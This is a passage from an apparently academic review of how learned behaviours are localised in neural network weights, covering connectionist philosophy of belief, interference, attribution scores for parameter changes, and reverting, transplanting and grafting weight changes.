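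The task did not require changing all four weights. Adding (2, −2, 0, 0) to the first unit's original weights would have produced the same two answers by changing only two. Gradient descent reaches the more spread-out solution because the squares of its changes sum to 4 instead of 8. A widely spread Δθ therefore does not prove that the behaviour needs many changes. In the leech model too, a more concentrated set of changes might have worked.

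Researchers also use the word "superposition" for something different. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another. Superposed storage concerns what the weights hold and does not require more patterns than dimensions. For example, k₁ and k₂ are two patterns in a four-dimensional space. Shi and colleagues also point out that a single unit can respond to several features even when the features' directions are orthogonal, because those directions do not line up with the units.

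### Can one stored item cause one answer?

If every weight contributes to every answer, it is unclear whether any part of the network can be the cause of a particular answer. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argues that in a certain kind of network, no part can. The paper challenges the everyday idea of belief. Suppose that Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying. The butler said he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train, but Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would support the conclusion, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether Clouseau reached it because of one belief, the other, or both. On this view, beliefs are separate items, each of which can affect a person's thinking on some occasions and not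 on others.

To show how a memory could lack separately stored items, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have fleas" (false). The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, connected by 68 weights. Many weights take part in every judgement, and any one weight helps to encode many statements. They therefore argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored version of one particular statement played a causal role in an answer. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and they saw no systematic match between those differences and the added fact. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist, but they left open whether it does work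 like this.

The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence about Δθ. Network B was trained separately on all 17 statements, so many of its differences from Network A may be unrelated to fish eggs. It would be better to compare Network A with the same network after further training on the new statement.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, identifies a different weakness in the main argument, which does not depend on that comparison. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no discrete part of the network represents a given proposition, the proposition's representation cannot play a causal role. This follows only if a cause has to be a discrete part, and they give no argument for that. As a comparison, Egan notes that geneticists can rightly say the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the condition, even if the complex of molecules that makes up the gene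 has no special significance in biochemistry.

The four-weight unit supports this reply. Its 2k₂ component is spread over every weight, which also hold the other stored item, but it contributes the whole answer when the input is k₂ and nothing when the input is k₁. Network A separates its stored items less cleanly. Its codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each contain eight 1s, six of them in the same positions. When a training step on one statement changes the weights into a hidden unit, that unit's input for the other statement therefore shifts three quarters as much. This overlap probably helped the network to answer correctly that cats have legs, which was not among its training statements. How far stored items can be separated thus varies from one network to another.

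Forster and Saidel's 1994 reply, *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offers a working counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread out. A causal explanation needs only one description under which the cause is distinct. It can therefore hold even if, as a sceptic may answer, nothing in such a network is really both discrete and distributed. The sceptic is right about the four-weight unit, where the direction is discrete and the weight changes are spread out.

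Ramsey and colleagues anticipated that someone might identify a belief with a pattern of activity, such as the values Network A's four hidden units take when it receives "Dogs have fur". They objected that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement, whereas a person believes for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The objection is fair, and it also matters for locating learning, because only the weights persist between inputs.

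One could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that in a network like theirs, these dispositions are functionally inseparable. But this isn't true of distributed storage in general. Subtracting (1, −1, 1, −1) from the four-weight unit removes its disposition to answer 2 to k₂ without changing its answer to k₁. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that discovering a hidden discrete code in such networks would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

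Later research on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, discussed in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found a direction in the model's activations corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge. Text about the bridge and pictures of it activated this direction, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The method yielded millions of such directions. This is good evidence that a distributed pattern can be a distinct cause, but the argument about belief requires more. Having a concept of a bridge is different from having a belief about where it is, and other bridges could activate the same direction. Finding the direction also doesn't show which weight changes gave the model its ability to use it.

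*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) discusses a related objection from the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies holds that a system has tacit knowledge of a fact only if a single mechanism produces all the answers that depend on that fact. But in a distributed network, the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles both. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. Language models place words of similar meaning close together, and edits to a model's stored facts often carry over to paraphrases, which suggests shared processing. This reply is plausible, but a mechanism common to all questions about the Eiffel Tower might also serve questions about many other things, so it need not be specific to the Eiffel Tower.

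Another reply, from Andy Clark, avoids the search for parts. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, I dial 999 because I believe there has been a car crash. I would not have dialled without that belief, but losing my belief that cats have fur would have made no difference. Stich responded in *Do True Believers Exist?* by returning to the Clouseau example. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion anyway. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in causing the conclusion.

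Reverting weight changes to test which ones matter has the same weakness, as Liao and colleagues' results with their chart-reading model illustrate. But with a network, unlike in Clouseau's case, we can also keep the suspected changes and revert the rest.

Tests on a single network also cannot show whether other networks store the same fact in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues argued that indefinitely many networks could store the fact that dogs have fur while having nothing relevant in common that a theory of units and weights could describe. By contrast, the motor neuron L7 is recognisable in every sea slug. Descriptions of activity may apply more widely across networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laakso and Cottrell found strongly similar activation patterns in networks of different structure that had learned the same task. Shea has proposed that clusters of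 such patterns, rather than individual units, carry content. If so, an explanation that names particular weights may hold for only one network, while an explanation in terms of patterns could extend to others.

### Interference between tasks

When answers share weights, learning one can disturb another. We can give the four-weight unit a third input, k₃ = ½(1, 1, 1, −1), which overlaps with both of the others. With weights (3, 1, 3, 1), the unit's answer to k₃ is 3. Training it on k₃ alone until that answer is 5 adds 2k₃ = (1, 1, 1, −1) to the weights. The answer to k₁ then rises from 4 to 5 and the answer to k₂ from 2 to 3, so both old answers are wrong. If we train on all three inputs together, the weights converge to (3, 3, 3, −1), which gives all three answers correctly.

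Rumelhart and McClelland's network for the past tense of English verbs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, behaved similarly. They trained it first on a set with many irregular verbs and then on 460 verbs that were mostly regular. As they introduced the regular verbs, the network tended to add the regular ending to irregular ones, producing forms such as "broked" for "broke". More training on the full set corrected this. The sharing also helped the network generalize fairly well to verbs it had never seen and pick up patterns among irregular ones, such as "send/sent" and "build/built".

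A short calculation shows why interference is evidence of shared weights. If a training step on task B changes the parameters by −η∇L_B, the loss on task A changes by approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

The product on the right is a sum over all the weights, and a weight adds to it only if it affects the loss on both tasks. So when training on one task makes performance on another worse or better, at least some of the weights that changed must affect both tasks. The calculation does not show how many. They could be a few weights close to the output, with the rest of each task depending on separate weights.

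A lack of interference does not show that two tasks use separate weights, because the terms of the sum can cancel. Learning the answer to k₂ changed every weight that the answer to k₁ depends on, but left that answer exactly as it was. Similarly, if a language model learns to answer in German and remains as good at arithmetic as before, its arithmetic may still depend on weights that the new training changed.

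## How are the parameter changes that matter found?

The surest way to find out whether a parameter change matters is to intervene on it, but a language model has far too many changes to test one by one. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied weights from an instruction-tuned Llama model into the model it was trained from, one part at a time. Testing all the MLP units of a 13-billion-parameter model this way took about 20 days on three graphics cards, while a gradient-based approximation ranked them in 28 seconds.

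Researchers therefore usually rank the changes first and intervene only on those near the top. Ranking requires the parameters from before and after training. The more informative rankings also require a number, B, that measures the behaviour. For the model that learned to answer in German, B could be the log-probability of a German answer minus that of an English one.

### How far the weights moved

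The simplest ranking sorts the weights by |Δθᵢ|, the distance each one moved. It needs no tolerance like the one Mukherjee and colleagues used, which can determine the result in advance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which also examines reinforcement learning, uses a threshold of 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in the same matrix. No weight moved that far in either a full fine-tuning run of a 14-billion-parameter model or a LoRA run of a 32-billion-parameter one. A ranking can still pick out the 5% of weights that moved most, however little they moved.

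Raw distances are hard to compare between layers, because a shift of 0.001 is large for a weight of 0.01 and tiny for a weight of 1. A common remedy is to divide by the original size. For layer l, the relative change is

δ⁽ˡ⁾ = ‖θ′⁽ˡ⁾ − θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖,

where θ and θ′ are the layer's weights before and after fine-tuning, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applies this formula to a model of orbital motion. Fine-tuning changed the early blocks by less than 2% and the deep ones by more than 10%. The paper takes this as support for the view that fine-tuning overwrote the model's knowledge of physics. However, the deep blocks would also show a large change if fine-tuning had added something there and left the physics intact.

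Dividing by the size of the original weight introduces its own bias, towards small weights. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) reports that these weights already tend to receive large gradients in fine-tuning, except in the final classification layer. *GEM* (2025) uses the ratio of gradient to weight to choose which weights to fine-tune, and finds that the chosen weights undergo the largest relative change. This is unsurprising, since both quantities are divided by the original weight. The finding that these weights also gave the largest estimated reduction in loss is more informative.

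The total change in a matrix depends on how many weights it contains. In a model trained to reason about chess, *The Weight of Silence* (2026) attributes 86.2% of the total squared change to the MLP matrices and 13.8% to attention. MLPs usually have more weights, so they would probably have the larger share even if every weight had moved equally far. But the gate, one of the three MLP matrices in each layer, accounted for 56.5% of the total, although it is normally no larger than either of the other two. Sun and colleagues also found especially large relative changes in the gates after instruction tuning, but cautioned that this was not a causal test.

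The main problem with all these measures is that they leave out what the changes do. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes training small subsets of LoRA's parameters in three Qwen models, with some subsets picked at random and others by importance scores. The random subsets moved about as far as the selected ones, but training them barely changed the models' most likely next tokens.

Comparing each layer's activations before and after training comes a little closer to behaviour. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, uses the same inputs for both models and checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that such measures can show where two models diverge, but not that the divergence produces the behaviour. A layer's activations can also change because its inputs have changed, so a difference in activations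 does not show that training changed that layer's weights.

### Multiplying the change by a gradient

A better score takes into account how sensitive the behaviour is to each weight:

sᵢ = Δθᵢ × ∂B/∂θᵢ.

The gradient estimates how much B rises per unit of change in the weight, so multiplying it by the weight's change estimates how much that change contributed to B. To score a unit or a layer, we add up the scores of its weights. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradients for every weight at once.

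This score also avoids a problem with ranking changes by size. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the network's function the same. But any change to the first layer is now twice as large, so a ranking by size would move that layer up. The gradient for that layer is half as large, so the score, which is the product of the two, stays the same.

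What the score estimates depends on where we evaluate the gradient. At the original parameters θ₀, it estimates how much B would increase if we kept only this change. At the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft, it estimates how much B would decrease if we reverted only this change. Both estimates assume that B changes linearly with the parameters, which is often false. For example, if B is the probability of a German answer and is already nearly 1, small changes to the weights hardly affect it. The gradient at θ_ft is then close to zero even for weights that the behaviour requires.

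Sun and colleagues measured how much accuracy the approximation loses. Their B was the similarity between the residual stream at one layer and a direction associated with an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters. The quick gradient ranking and the slow exact one shared 66–68% of their top 20 attention heads (the parallel parts into which an attention layer divides). For the top 1,000 MLP units, the overlap was far above chance but fell from 80% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 53% at 8 billion and 49% at 13 billion.

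### Integrated gradients

Averaging the gradient over the whole way from one value to another deals with the flat stretches. This method, integrated gradients, became well known in research on language models through *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, which looked for MLP units that store facts. The input is a prompt such as "The capital of France is", together with the correct answer. For a unit with activation a, the score is

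a × ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂a (αa) dα,

where P is the probability of the correct answer and α raises the activation from zero to its normal value. In practice, one adds up the gradients at a series of steps. If all the other units stay fixed, the integral is simply the difference between P with the unit at its normal value and P with the unit silenced.

This score measures how much the finished model depends on a unit, not how much training changed the unit. The result also depends on treating zero as the natural baseline, although a unit's output may rarely be zero in normal use.

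To rank changes, we can integrate over the parameters instead, moving all of them together in a straight line from θ₀ to θ_ft:

cᵢ = Δθᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂B/∂θᵢ (θ₀ + αΔθ) dα.

These scores add up to the whole change in B. However, the line passes through networks that never existed during training.

### Credit along the training path

Loss Change Allocation, the method that Lan and colleagues introduced in 2019, follows the route that training took. A very small step changes the loss L by the sum of ∂L/∂θᵢ dθᵢ over all the parameters. Adding up these contributions from the start of training to the end gives

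L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = Σᵢ ∫ (∂L/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ,

with each integral taken along the path of the parameters. The i-th integral is the credit of parameter i, and it is negative if the parameter's movements lowered the loss on balance. The credits add up exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Replacing L with B would give credits for a behaviour.

Real training moves in finite steps, so the integral has to be approximated. Using only the gradient at the beginning of each step overstated the fall in loss by 75% in the best of nine set-ups and by more than 4,000% in the worst. Lan and colleagues therefore combined the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of each step in the proportions 1:4:1, and divided the step further where necessary. This brought the total error below 1%. The method requires computing gradients over the entire training set at every step, so they could use it only on small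 and medium-sized networks.

The total change in f is the same along any path between the same two endpoints, but each parameter's share of it can differ. For example, if f = θ₁θ₂ and the parameters move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), f rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to θ₁ is θ₂, and the gradient with respect to θ₂ is θ₁. On a straight path, both parameters equal t as t goes from 0 to 1, so each has a share of ∫₀¹ t dt = ½. If θ₁ moves first instead, θ₂ is still 0 during that move, so f stays at 0 and θ₁'s share is 0. θ₂ then moves while θ₁ is 1, so θ₂'s share is 1.

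| Score | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change, at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × change, at the end | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Credit, straight path | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Credit, θ₁ moves first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit, θ₂ moves first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows do not add up to the change in f, but they correctly predict the effects of interventions. Keeping either change alone gives f = 0, so neither is sufficient, and reverting either one loses the entire change in f, so both are necessary. The last two rows add up correctly but assign no credit to a necessary change.

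Training took this path, which is a good reason to use the credits as a history of the run. But two runs could reach the same parameters by different routes and receive different credits, even though every experiment on the finished networks would give identical results. A parameter can even receive credit without any net change. If θ₁ goes from 0 to 1, then θ₂ does the same, and then θ₁ returns to 0, the credits are −1 for θ₁ and +1 for θ₂, although θ₁ has no change left to revert in the finished network.

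Lan and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers. At a typical step, only 50–58% of the parameters that affected the loss lowered it, and individual parameters switched between lowering and raising it. More surprisingly, the first and last layers of a ResNet-20 network consistently raised the loss over training as a whole, across ten runs.

Lan and colleagues froze those two layers at their initial values to test whether the network would learn better without training them. Freezing the last layer lowered the final loss, but freezing the first did not, because the other layers, especially its neighbours, then reduced the loss less. A layer's credit therefore does not predict what will happen without its changes, since the remaining layers also change differently. A further experiment also showed that altering one layer's training affects the others. The usual training procedure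 bases each update partly on gradients from earlier steps, so updates lag behind the current gradient. When Lan and colleagues shortened this lag for the last layer only, that layer began to reduce the loss, while neighbouring layers began to increase it.

Later work made the credits more specific. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses them to study translation models, adding up each parameter's credit over a chosen interval of training. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by training example and by direction in parameter space. To a first approximation, the credit of direction b for example x in one step is

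⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩,

or the slope of that example's loss along b times the distance moved along b. They chose directions in which the loss curves sharply and added a correction for the curvature.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping the output digits whose loss fell at similar times. Some digits require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped digits by overall loss curves, 51% of the digits in the purest group involved a carry. Grouping by credits for individual parameters raised this to 79%, and grouping by credits for directions raised it to 97%. This is encouraging evidence that a skill can match a direction better than it matches any set of weights. However, the tests used models of at most 40 million parameters, and the method needs many copies of the model saved during training.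 They also acknowledge that one of their directions may combine several concepts.

Credits that add up to the total do not necessarily predict the effects of interventions. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods that divide an output among input features. If such a method's scores are linear and add up to the total, it can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to small changes in its input. The theorem does not directly concern weights, but the example f = θ₁θ₂ shows a similar failure.

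Arora and colleagues instead train the ranking, giving each group of weights an adjustable score. At every step, the method draws a random number k, builds a mixed model that takes roughly the k top-scoring groups from one version of the model and the rest from the other, and adjusts the scores according to how the mixed model behaves. After a single update, the scores are expected to be equivalent to a form of integrated gradients, and further training can improve on them. On one behaviour that two Llama models had acquired in instruction tuning, reverting a small share of the weights removed much of the behaviour whether the ranking came from gradients or from training, but the gradient-based choice did more damage to the models' other abilities. Because the training optimizes for sets of weights that work, the selection resembles grafting more than a neutral measurement of each weight.

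### Does an old ranking predict new changes?

Many researchers want to rank the parts of a network before training, so that they can train only the relevant ones and leave other abilities intact. This works only if the same parts matter before and after training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested that assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Throughout fine-tuning, they repeatedly searched for the circuit behind each task, meaning a small set of weight matrices and connections that reproduces the model's performance. Most runs combined training on a target task, such as arithmetic, with training on science questions to preserve the model's existing abilities.

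The circuits changed during training, and their attention parts changed most. Chen and colleagues measured this by adding up how much the estimated effect of each connection had changed. In Mistral, the total for two tasks that involve copying or reversing patterns was about 1.6 for attention and 0.8 for MLPs, in the study's units. For two tasks about facts, it was about 1.2 and 0.4. The circuits changed even when the model already answered the target task's training examples correctly. Some of this change may be noise in the search. For arithmetic, the attention effects estimated from two random fifths of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.45.

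The more important test compared three ways of training Mistral. One trained all the parts, another trained only the 800 parts that the search had identified beforehand, and the third trained 800 parts chosen at random, with the same proportion of attention and MLP matrices as the identified ones. Training the identified parts gave better accuracy than training everything, but training the random parts worked about as well, so the improvement doesn't show that the search found the parts that matter. With 500 to 4,000 trainable parts, accuracy on arithmetic was 71–76% for the identified parts and 72–75% for the random ones. Chen and colleagues see an advantage for the identified parts at 3,000 to 3,500, but a set that large includes nearly 80% of the network's parts.

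Chen and colleagues suggest that other studies have reported a benefit from locating the right parts because those studies mostly concern facts, which depend more on the slower-moving MLPs. They trained the model to forget either a set of biology facts or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. Forgetting reached 73.6% with the identified parts and 71.6% with random parts on the biology facts, compared with 95.5% and 95.2% on the pattern skill. Locating the parts helped more with facts, as predicted, but a gap of two percentage points on one set of facts is weak evidence for a general rule.

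Of the methods compared, those based on gradients seemed to predict the changes best. Training only the parts selected by a gradient-based search moved the arithmetic circuit by 1.27, compared with 1.42 and 1.55 for two other search methods. Two further gradient-based rankings gave 1.29 and 1.31. This makes sense, because gradient descent takes its first step along the current gradient. But a small movement is only indirect evidence that a method predicted the changes, and less movement did not always mean higher accuracy. The gradient-based search reached 73% on arithmetic, against 74% for the method with the largest movement, though it scored higher on a task about gendered pronouns, 91% to 84%.

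Chen and colleagues also trained the whole model, found the circuit in the trained model, and then trained only the parts of the original model that make up that circuit. This clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic. Locating the circuit was therefore useful, but they could find it only after the training it was supposed to guide.

### From a ranking to an experiment

To explain a change that has already happened, researchers can rank parameters using their values from before and after it, without predicting anything. The ranking still only gives candidates to revert or keep, and certain errors are common enough to plan for.

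Differences in scale between layers can put a whole layer at the top of the ranking even if its changes matter little. One safeguard is to draw the random control from the same layers and the same kinds of matrix as the candidates. Chen and colleagues did this for attention and MLPs. If the candidates still do better than the control, their advantage is not merely due to the layer they came from.

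Weights that work together are harder to find, because every score for a single weight assumes something about the others. Sun and colleagues found groups of early MLP units whose joint removal made the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single unit accounted for it. Changes can also be redundant. In the chart-reading model of Liao and colleagues, either of two groups of changes could produce most of the learned behaviour, so reverting one group at a time would underrate both. Testing increasingly large sets of candidates is therefore better than stopping after the top few have failed individually.

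A ranking may also apply to only one training run. *The Weight of Silence* compares two sets of weight changes from reinforcement learning on chess and finds them almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.034 (identical directions would give 1). The runs began from different versions of the model and trained different styles of reasoning, so these differences, as well as the random seed, could explain the result. The ten ResNet-20 runs suggest that results for whole layers may be more repeatable. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting point with several seeds would show directly which candidates recur.

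Sun and colleagues used the fast gradient score to shortlist MLP units, then tested the leading candidates by transplanting their weights. The transplant test guards against false positives but cannot recover units the shortlist missed, which in their largest model were about half of the top 1,000. If reverting the shortlisted changes leaves the behaviour intact, the important changes may have ranked too low to be tested.

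## What do undoing and transplanting changes show?

Researchers test the candidates from a ranking by changing the weights and measuring the behaviour again. The four criteria that neuroscientists apply to synaptic memory translate into simple operations on a network. Researchers can detect a change by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones, and mimic learning by installing the selected changes in a copy of the original network. They can prevent learning by freezing the selected parameters and repeating the training, and erase it by restoring the selected parameters of the trained network to their old values.

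These operations are much easier to control in a network than in an animal. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, argue that language models are ahead of brains in experimental access, though not in memory itself. Researchers can change chosen weights, repeat the same experiment and measure the side effects. Much of this control is possible because a network is a file that anyone can copy exactly. An edited network and its controls can therefore start from the same state and answer the same questions, whereas trained and untrained slugs are always different animals. Researchers can also restore a weight exactly, but erasure in the cultured slug neurons brought the number of varicosities back to normal and left a different set. Salehjahromi and colleagues also warn that a component with a strong causal effect may be one important step in a distributed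 process and need not hold a fact by itself.

Freezing is the hardest of the four operations to interpret. It requires a second training run, in which the other weights can learn what the frozen ones would have learned. If the behaviour still appears, training can produce it without changing the frozen weights, but the original run may have produced it by changing them. Installing and restoring avoid this problem because they test the changes made in the original run.

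### Reversion and retention

Let A be the network's score on the behaviour, such as its accuracy, and let C be the set of parameters under test. Reversion starts from the trained network and restores C to its old values. Its result is a cost:

cost(C) = A(trained) − A(reverted).

Retention restores everything except C, which amounts to adding only C's changes to the original network. Its result is the share of the gain that comes back:

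recovery(C) = [A(retained) − A(original)] / [A(trained) − A(original)].

Dividing the drop in performance from restoring C by the total gain puts both results on the same scale. Since restoring C is the same as keeping all the other changes, this ratio equals one minus the recovery of everything outside C. If the effects of the changes add up, the ratio also equals the recovery of C and the two tests agree, but otherwise they can disagree completely.

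Suppose that training moves two parameters from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and that a behaviour f rises from 0 to 1. The results for θ₁ depend on how f combines the two:

| Behaviour | Cost of reverting θ₁ | Recovery from keeping only θ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| f = θ₁ | 1 | 1 |
| f = ½(θ₁ + θ₂) | ½ | ½ |
| f = min(1, θ₁ + θ₂) | 0 | 1 |
| f = θ₁θ₂ | 1 | 0 |
| f = θ₂ | 0 | 0 |

With min(1, θ₁ + θ₂), either change alone is enough, so reverting θ₁ loses nothing and keeping only θ₁ recovers everything. With the product, both changes are necessary and neither has any effect alone. Reverting θ₁ has no effect on min(1, θ₁ + θ₂) or on f = θ₂, which does not depend on θ₁, so a researcher who runs only that test cannot distinguish the two. Keeping only θ₁ gives zero for both the product and f = θ₂, so that test alone cannot distinguish them either.

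Accuracy often behaves like min(1, θ₁ + θ₂). A classifier is right whenever the correct answer has the highest score, even by a small margin. Several parameter changes can each add to that margin, and once it is large enough, removing one of them doesn't affect accuracy.

### An image model with overlapping changes

The chart-reading model of Liao and colleagues is close to this case. Undoing the changes to its attention value and output (VO) matrices did not reduce its accuracy, although those changes alone could produce most of the gain.

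Liao and colleagues had been matching directions in the VO changes with short text descriptions. On the charts, 41 of the 96 attention heads they examined had changes with a recognisable financial meaning, while training on the same images with generic captions produced no such heads. They nevertheless originally expected the VO changes to do little. They hypothesised that reverting these changes would lower performance by at most five percentage points and that keeping only them would recover at most 25% of the gain, while the MLP changes alone would recover at least half. The hypothesis failed because keeping only the VO changes recovered more than 25% of the gain in all five settings, although on the charts the reversion test alone would have seemed to confirm it.

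The other settings used photographs of flowers, satellite images of land and photographs of aircraft, with a repeat of the flower task on a smaller version of CLIP. In each case, training changed only the last six layers of the part of the model that processes images. The table shows the accuracy lost by undoing changes and the accuracy recovered by transplanting them, both as shares of the gain in accuracy.

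| Task | Accuracy before and after | VO cost | VO recovery | MLP cost | MLP recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 0% | 81% | 2% | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 7% | 55% | 24% | 86% |
| Satellite images | 47.0%, 97.7% | 2% | 87% | 5% | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 14% | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7%, 97.4% | 11% | 44% | 45% | 81% |

In every task, transplanting a group of changes recovers more performance than undoing it removes, so the groups overlap in what they can do. The overlap is greatest for charts and satellite images. Liao and colleagues count any loss of up to five percentage points as low, which puts the flower task on the larger model in the same class. But training had added only 20 points on that task, so the five points lost by undoing the MLP changes are a quarter of the gain.

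The study's figures for the correct answer's lead over its closest rival suggest that most of this overlap comes from the ceiling on accuracy. Liao and colleagues tested the query and key matrices as well as VO and the MLPs. In accuracy, the separate recoveries of the three groups add up to 1.3 to 2.2 times the gain, depending on the task. In the average lead, they add up to 0.84 to 1.12 times the gain, close to what we would expect if each group contributed its own share. Keeping only the VO changes recovers 23–28% of the gain in the lead, and keeping only the MLP changes recovers 47–69%. Reverting VO reduced the lead in all five settings, including the charts. The model may therefore have learned less redundantly than the accuracy figures suggest, with many partial contributions that add up to more than a correct answer needs.

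Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison in all five settings, using ten random selections of weights in each. Every selection was the same size as VO, one sixth of the weights in the matrices concerned. VO recovered 48–82% of the improvement in loss, a measure less sensitive to the ceiling than accuracy, while the random selections recovered 26–61% on average. VO did better than all ten selections in every setting, and the ten differed from one another by at most 0.3 percentage points, so chance does not explain its lead. The random selections matched VO in the number of weights but not in how far the weights had moved, so VO may owe some of its advantage to larger changes.

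The query and key matrices are a useful comparison because together they contain as many weights as VO. Keeping only their changes recovered 11–47% of the improvement in loss, less than the random selections did in every setting. Keeping the changes to an intact part of the network is therefore not always better than keeping the changes to randomly picked weights, which makes the VO result more impressive.

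Two groups can recover similar accuracy by getting different images right. On the charts, 79% of the original model's mistakes were corrected by both the VO-only and MLP-only models, but each model corrected so many that a large overlap was almost inevitable. On the aircraft, 345 of 1,379 mistakes were corrected by both, and the two models gave the same wrong answer on another 448. Counting how often two models agree would include these shared wrong answers and so exaggerate how much useful learning the models share.

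### Searching for a small set that works

Liao and colleagues chose which parts to keep by their place in the architecture. Grafting instead searches for parameters that work when kept. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced it with a mask γ, a list with a 1 for every parameter whose change is kept and a 0 for every other:

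θ_graft = θ₀ + γ ⊙ Δθ,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The search looks for a mask with few 1s that gives the grafted model a low loss on the task. Gradient descent cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice, so Panigrahi and colleagues gave each parameter a continuous score and used a function that turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. The search began with the parameters that had moved furthest and took 100 steps, adding some parameters and dropping others.

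They applied this to RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on each of 13 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The selected regions contained at most 0.01% of the parameters, or fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, average accuracy on single-sentence tasks fell from 92.0% in the fine-tuned models to 91.3% in the grafted ones. On sentence-pair tasks, the average score fell from 84.3% to 80.9%. Regions this small did much worse when they consisted of the parameters that had changed most, or of random ones.

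Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafting recovers over 95% of the fine-tuned performance, but they measure this as a share of the final accuracy. On a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, grafting scored 84.7% and the full fine-tuned model scored 88.0%, so grafting reached 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Since guessing would score about 50%, grafting recovered only 91% of the improvement over guessing, which is still striking for so few parameters.

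The parameters the search selects may not be the ones that training relied on. Specifying one choice of 8,500 parameters out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, while the labels of 8,192 training sentences in a task with two possible answers contain at most 8,192 bits. The search therefore has more than enough freedom to fit the labels, and because it uses them, it could learn part of the task itself by choosing useful entries of Δθ, instead of finding where fine-tuning had stored the task. Testing on new sentences rules out mere memorisation but not this possibility. A good control would be to run the same search on the weight difference from an unrelated task. If it found an equally good graft there, the graft's performance would be mostly due to the search.

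One result suggests that the search cannot find a good small graft in every weight difference. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent for most of their experiments, but when they fine-tuned the model on a single task with AdamW, a widely used variant that scales the step for each parameter separately, they found no very small region that performed well. They found such regions again when they added a penalty on the total movement of the parameters during training. So the success of grafting reflects something about Δθ, but whether a small sufficient set exists depends on the training method as well as the task.

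The set is also unlikely to be unique. In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the same objective but penalised the size of the mask directly, without starting from the parameters that had moved most. They kept 1% of the parameters and recovered over 99% of the performance. In RoBERTa-base, they found the selection concentrated in the layer normalizations, which rescale activations. This must refer to how often the search picked such parameters, because the model has fewer than 40,000 of them, too few to make up most of a 1% region. Panigrahi and colleagues' much smaller regions drew mainly on the value matrices and the first MLP matrices, as well as on layer normalizations. The comparison is inexact because the regions differ in size, but it is a reason to doubt that either search found the only location of a skill.

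A graft also doesn't reproduce everything that fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned models were overconfident. On the question-answering task, their predicted probabilities differed from their accuracy by 10.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.0 for the grafted models. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that grafting captures a purer form of the skill. They may be right, but it also means that changes outside the graft altered the model's confidence, and an explanation of the fine-tuned model has to include them.

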